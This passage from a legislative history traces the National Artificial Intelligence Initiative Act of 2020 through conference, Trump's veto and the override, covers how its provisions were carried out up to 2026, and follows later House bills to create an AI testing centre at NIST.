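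Johnson welcomed the vote the next day in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairwoman Johnson Applauds Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence Initiative in NDAA* (2020). She said she was proud that "language developed in our Committee" had passed the House. She expected the Initiative to "make investments in research, development, and the education and training of an AI workforce", though Horn's text had not authorized any money for them.

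### The conference

The Senate passed its own defense bill on 23 July by 86 votes to 14. The bill had no equivalent of Division E, so negotiators had only one version of the AI Act to consider. But the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NSF, NIST and NOAA, had its own proposal, the Advancing Artificial Intelligence Research Act. Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, had introduced it in June. Its other backers included Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the committee's Republican chairman.

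In December, House and Senate negotiators released the conference report, which still included Division E in heavily rewritten form. The House approved it on 8 December by 335 votes to 78, and the Senate followed on 11 December by 84 to 13. Both margins were large enough to override Trump's threatened veto.

AI probably influenced few of these votes. The administration requested $731.7 billion for the programmes in the defense bill, according to *FY2021 National Defense Authorization Act*, a Congressional Research Service report (Towell 2021). The final law authorizes about $1.07 billion for AI at NSF and the Energy Department in its first year, or about 0.15 per cent of that sum. The votes show that Congress was willing to accept the AI Act, but they are poor evidence of how many members actively supported it.

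### Three versions of the Act

The middle column below gives the text Horn offered at the markup, before the House added the NOAA centre. The last column follows *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), the chapter of the United States Code (the official collection of federal laws) that contains most of the Act.

| | H.R. 6216, March 2020 | Horn's amendment, July 2020 | Enacted law |
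|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Nine | The same nine | None |
| Defense Department | Sits on the Interagency Committee but cannot fund institutes | Sits on the committee and can fund institutes | Can fund institutes; the Initiative must coordinate civilian, military and intelligence work |
| Department running the Advisory Committee | Energy | Energy | Commerce |
| Artificial general intelligence | Advisory Committee follows progress | The same, plus a warning about "self-aware or uncontrollable" systems | Advisory Committee follows progress |
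| Ethics statements | Required from NSF and Energy Department applicants | Required from the same applicants | Both agencies report to Congress on options for requiring them |
| Funding, 2021 to 2025 | $6.34 billion for NIST, NSF and the Energy Department | No sums | NSF and Energy Department sums as in H.R. 6216; $10 million for the NOAA centre in 2021 |
| Main new sections | | Research resource task force; sense of Congress on benefits and harms | Task force; NOAA centre; subcommittee on law enforcement; NSF trial of faster grants |
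| Expiry | None | None | The Initiative ends ten years after 1 January 2021 |

Johnson's biggest loss was the requirement that applicants submit an ethics statement. Instead, NSF and the Energy Department must each report to Congress on options for requiring an ethics or risk statement, within six months of the publication of a National Academies study on how to govern computing research. In its report, NSF may consider such a rule for "all or a subset of applications", so the negotiators also left open whether it should cover every application, a point on which the bill's supporters had disagreed.

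They also replaced one of the Initiative's four original purposes, maximizing the benefits of AI "for all American people", with coordinating civilian, military and intelligence research. The March version had kept the Defense Department at some distance. Other new clauses bar the Initiative from affecting intelligence agencies' sources and methods, directing their activities or changing the classification of their information.

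The rules for coordinating agencies became looser. H.R. 6216 named 18 agencies that had to sit on the Interagency Committee, whereas under the law the White House science director and each agency agree on whether that agency joins. The strategic plan no longer has to explain how the government will track AI's contribution to economic growth. The committee's annual report to Congress still covers spending, but the law requires a breakdown for only six departments and agencies. The report also no longer has to assess how well agencies are carrying out the plan.

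In its NSF provisions, the law omits the graduate traineeships and fellowships that both earlier versions contained. It keeps Horn's grants for recruiting professors but restricts them to certain universities, including those that serve minority students and those in states eligible for a special NSF programme. A single general sentence replaces the long list of research subjects. The law also adds a five-year NSF trial of faster grants, with short applications and mainly internal review, starting with AI. The trial appears in neither H.R. 6216 nor Horn's text, so it most likely came from the Senate Commerce Committee's bill.

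The Senate Commerce Committee's involvement may also explain why the Commerce Department replaced the Energy Department as the home of the Advisory Committee. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees the Commerce Department, which is NIST's parent department, while another Senate committee handles energy.

The Advisory Committee's duties grew to include advising on job losses, legal responsibility for what AI systems do, and the use of AI in government services. A new subcommittee would advise the President on AI in law enforcement, including whether police use of face recognition needed further limits. Civil rights and disability rights organizations, which H.R. 6216 did not mention, appear in five places in the law, including the rules on who may sit on the Advisory Committee.

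These changes suggest that many people helped write the final text. Under H.R. 6216, the Interagency Committee's annual report would have gone to two congressional committees, one in each chamber, but under the law it goes to 15, including those responsible for intelligence, the courts, health and education. Not all of them necessarily took part in the drafting, but the list fits the new clauses on intelligence, policing and job training.

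The NOAA section shows signs of late editing. The House amendment had placed the centre at the environmental data archive, but the law requires NOAA to "establish, a Center for Artificial Intelligence" and names no location. The stray comma probably marks where negotiators cut the archive's name.

### Who could claim the Act

On the day the House approved the conference report, Johnson and Lucas called the Act a "bipartisan achievement" of their committee in a statement published by the House Science Committee Republicans. They thanked the Senate Commerce Committee, the two Armed Services committees and "the many other Committees" that had contributed. They also said that technological progress need not come at the expense of safety or fairness, but did not mention that the ethics requirement had been removed. Portman and Heinrich presented the Act's passage as the passage of their own bill,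 S. 1558.

The law's wording strongly suggests that it came from H.R. 6216, the House committee's March bill. The law has the same title and five-part structure, and its definition of AI is identical. The funding figures are even stronger evidence. Horn's text had none, but the law authorizes the same sums as H.R. 6216 for NSF and the Energy Department in each year. The negotiators must have taken the figures from H.R. 6216 or from a text that copied it.

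Two shared mistakes are further evidence that the law reused earlier text. H.R. 6216 creates an "Initiative Office" but in one place calls it the "Initiative Coordination Office", and the law repeats the mistake. Horn's section on the task force refers once to the "National Sciences Foundation", with an extra "s", and so does the law.

By contrast, the law lacks the most distinctive parts of the senators' 2019 proposal, such as the limit on industry's seats on the advisory committee. Its new emphasis on connecting civilian and military research is closer to the aim stated in Bill Sponsor's *S. 1558* (2019), which is research "for the economic and national security of the United States". But a similar purpose is not enough to support the senators' claim that their bill had passed.

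Portman and Heinrich have a better claim to some of the ideas. They proposed a national AI initiative in S. 1558, ten months before Johnson and Lucas did, and with S. 3890 they supported a task force much like Eshoo's. But Lipinski and Reed's GrAITR Act was older than S. 1558, so Lipinski and Reed have a stronger case than either senator if credit belongs to whoever first put the basic design into a bill.

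## The veto, the override and the law in use, December 2020 to 2026

Trump vetoed the defense bill, which contained the AI Act, on 23 December 2020. Congress had sent it to the White House on 11 December, so he took all ten days, not counting Sundays, that the Constitution gives a president to decide. That left the bill's supporters little time to override the veto, because the bill would lapse when that Congress ended on 3 January 2021.

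### The veto message

Trump's main complaint was that the bill did not repeal Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. In his veto message, printed in the Congressional Record (2020), he argued that Section 230 helps foreign disinformation spread and so threatens national security and elections.

He also objected to the renaming of military bases, which he called an attempt to "wash away history". He did not mention that the bases were named after Confederate soldiers. His remaining objections were to a cap on the military construction money a president could use in a national emergency, an amendment that he said would slow the spread of 5G mobile networks, and limits on withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, Germany and South Korea. He considered the limits on withdrawals unconstitutional.

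The message never mentions AI or suggests that Trump opposed the AI Act, and within three weeks his White House was carrying it out. SpacePolicyOnline's *Senate Joins House in Overriding Trump Veto of FY2021 Defense Authorization Bill* identified Section 230 and the base names as the real points of contention.

### The override votes

The House voted to override the veto on 28 December by 322 to 87, which was 49 votes more than the 273 needed for two thirds of the members voting. The Senate followed on 1 January 2021 by 81 to 13, which was 18 votes more than the 63 it needed. The defense bill, including the AI Act, became law that day.

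Both votes are weak evidence of support for the AI provisions. Mac Thornberry of Texas, the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told members that they were voting on "the exact same bill" they had passed 20 days earlier. He and the committee's Democratic chairman, Adam Smith of Washington, spoke about military pay, China and a recent Russian cyberattack. The only reference to AI in the House debate, as printed in the Congressional Record, is a few words in a long statement by Sheila Jackson Lee, a Texas Democrat, mostly about the base names and the history of Black and Native American servicemembers. In the Senate's closing speeches, also printed there, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee discussed cybersecurity and China but not AI.

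The roll call in the Congressional Record is even better evidence. Randy Weber, one of the six original sponsors of H.R. 6216, voted to sustain the veto, and so did Tom Reed, who had introduced the GrAITR Act with Lipinski. Neither man was probably voting against his own AI policy. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also voted to sustain the veto, yet by 2026 he was chairing the House Science Committee as it approved bills to extend the Act. Party mattered more, since 66 Republicans but only 20 Democrats voted against the override, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 253*.

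### What became of the main provisions

The White House launched the Initiative Office on 12 January 2021, eleven days after the Act became law. Its announcement presented the office as the next step in four years of work by the Trump administration, including its AI strategy and research institutes. Lynne Parker, the deputy chief technology officer of the United States, became the office's founding director, according to ACM SIGAI's *OSTP News* (2021), a notice from a computer scientists' society. The Select Committee on AI, the officials who already coordinated Trump's 2019 executive order, would oversee the office. The administration could move fast because the Act mostly added a small office to bodies that already existed.

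The Biden administration published the strategic plan in May 2023, almost five months after the two-year deadline. The second Trump administration asked for public comments on a replacement in April 2025. By then more senior officials were leading AI policy. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 carried the names of the White House science director, Michael Kratsios; the President's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks; and the Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, who was also acting as national security adviser. The Act requires an Initiative Office, but a president can still decide how much influence it has.

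The Advisory Committee had the slowest start. Its first report was due within a year of enactment, but the Commerce Department did not name the committee's 27 members until April 2022, and the report followed in May 2023. Moving the committee from the Energy Department to Commerce may have slowed the appointments, though a change of administration would probably have delayed them anyway. In January 2025 the committee was preparing advice for the incoming Trump administration. The Act exempts the committee from the usual two-year expiry, but it still depends on the Commerce Department to appoint members and call meetings.

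NIST published the risk management framework on 26 January 2023, 25 days after the two-year deadline. The framework divides risk management into four functions. An organization first decides who is responsible for AI risks ("govern") and works out where a system will operate and whom it could affect ("map"). It then tests the system ("measure") and acts on the results ("manage"). In July 2024 NIST added a companion guide to the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

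The framework survived the change of administration in 2025. Trump revoked President Joe Biden's main executive order on AI on the first day of the new term, but the framework was based on the Act, not on that order. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. The Act requires NIST to keep the framework up to date but leaves most of its content to the agency, so an administration can change much of it without new legislation. The framework is also less voluntary in practice than its drafters described. A Texas law passed in 2025, for example, gives companies a legal defence if they substantially comply with NIST's generative AI guide or a similar framework.

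The task force on a national research resource began work in June 2021 and delivered its final report in January 2023. It recommended building the resource for $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide that money, so NSF started a smaller pilot in January 2024, using computing time, data and software from other agencies and from companies. The pilot also continued after the change of administration, and the AI Action Plan called for a permanent operation to follow it.

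In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to write the resource into law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, worried that as computing costs rise, advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies". Gil and Selman gave much the same warning in their 2019 roadmap. Eshoo's 2020 proposal has led to a plan and a pilot, but after more than five years the resource itself does not exist.

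The research institutes grew steadily, but the Act made less difference to them than to anything else it covered. NSF added 11 institutes in 2021 and seven in 2023, and by 2025 the network had nearly 30. In July 2025, under the second Trump administration, NSF and private partners announced $100 million for five institutes, some of them renewals from the first group of 2020. The Act lets other civilian agencies fund institutes, but the Agriculture Department had already funded two of the first seven. Awards have stayed near their original size, far below what the roadmap proposed for its centres.

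### Money authorized and money provided

The gap between authorized and appropriated money is easiest to see for NSF as a whole, because Congress funds the agency mainly through a few broad accounts. The CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law on semiconductors and research, authorized about $15.6 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, 42 per cent less. NSF had to fit its AI programmes into that smaller budget, regardless of how much the 2020 Act authorized for them.

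Conversely, a programme can get money without an authorization. The Biden administration created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a NIST office that tests AI systems, as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It still lacked a formal authorization from Congress in 2026, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. Yet Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal year 2026. An authorization matters less for funding than for giving a programme a stated purpose and making it harder for a later administration to close.

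### A definition that spread

The most widely reused part of the Act is probably its definition of AI. Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted it by reference, as did the AI order Trump signed in January 2025, three days after revoking Biden's. The definition also appears in bills, including a 2026 Senate bill on voluntary AI standards.

The definition therefore has more uses than its drafters planned. It arguably excludes programs with handwritten rules, which matters more when a law or order uses the definition to decide which systems must meet a requirement. White House rules on agencies' own use of AI, however, rely on a different definition, from the defense bill for fiscal year 2019.

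### The ethics statement returns

The CHIPS and Science Act also built directly on the 2020 text. It directed NIST to continue the work that the AI Act had assigned to it, and it revived the ethics statement that negotiators had removed in 2020. Section 10343 gave NSF two years to change its instructions so that applicants would address ethical and social considerations where applicable. These could include foreseeable risks to society and ways to reduce them, as in H.R. 6216. In late 2023, NSF asked the public how to carry this out.

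Johnson, who still chaired the House Science Committee in 2022, thus recovered much of what she had lost. The new rule is not limited to AI, which fits the committee's broad reading of the original clause rather than Tegmark's narrower one. But it applies only to NSF, whereas H.R. 6216 would also have covered the Energy Department.

### Bills to add an AI testing centre

In September 2024 the House Science Committee, which Lucas by then chaired, approved nine bills, most of them on AI. One, Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, would have amended the 2020 Act to create a centre at NIST for evaluating AI systems. The House never passed it, and it lapsed in January 2025.

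Obernolte tried again in 2026 with two bills. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Obernolte introduced the first, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), on 27 April. The bill would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, starting with changes to the 2020 Act's definitions (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Its education provisions include AI scholarships and fellowships at NSF, whereas the 2020 negotiators had cut the traineeships and fellowships in H.R. 6216.

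The House referred H.R. 8516 to seven committees, including those on the judiciary, agriculture and taxation. This is a procedural problem that H.R. 6216, which went to a single committee, did not have. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) showed no action after the referral as of early September 2026.

The centre moved ahead in a narrower bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The American Institute of Physics tracking page *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill's introduction on 18 June and its approval by the House Science Committee on 25 June. Roll Call reported that the vote was unanimous.

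The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would add section 5304 to the part of the Act that covers NIST and rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers to test their systems, in classified settings if necessary, for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear threats. It would also compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries. Its director would have no power to regulate, and no level of government could use information a developer shared to regulate the activity concerned.

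The new section keeps the voluntary approach of the 2020 Act but focuses on national and economic security. It mentions neither fairness nor bias, whereas H.R. 6216 grouped safety with fairness, privacy and explainability under the word "trustworthy". The bill would also keep the Act's definition of AI and add definitions of an "AI model" and an "AI system". The result is slightly circular, since the Act already defines AI as "a machine-based system" and the bill would define an AI system as a product that uses AI.

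As in 2020, the text contains remnants of earlier drafts. The heading of its second section, "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", is almost the title of Obernolte's 2024 bill, and the entry for the Act's table of contents still uses the centre's old name. The bill would authorize money for six fiscal years, although the section would expire five years after enactment.

The main disagreement in committee was over money. The bill would authorize $20 million a year. Obernolte called this "insufficient" for the centre's duties and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially hired technical experts. Babin said he supported a higher sum but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. A separate draft, which Obernolte was leading with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorize $100 million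 a year and combine the centre with safety rules for the most advanced models. It would also override many state AI laws, which is far more contentious than anything in the 2020 Act.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills House committees approved that summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. H.R. 8516 and H.R. 9363 will lapse unless Congress passes them before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
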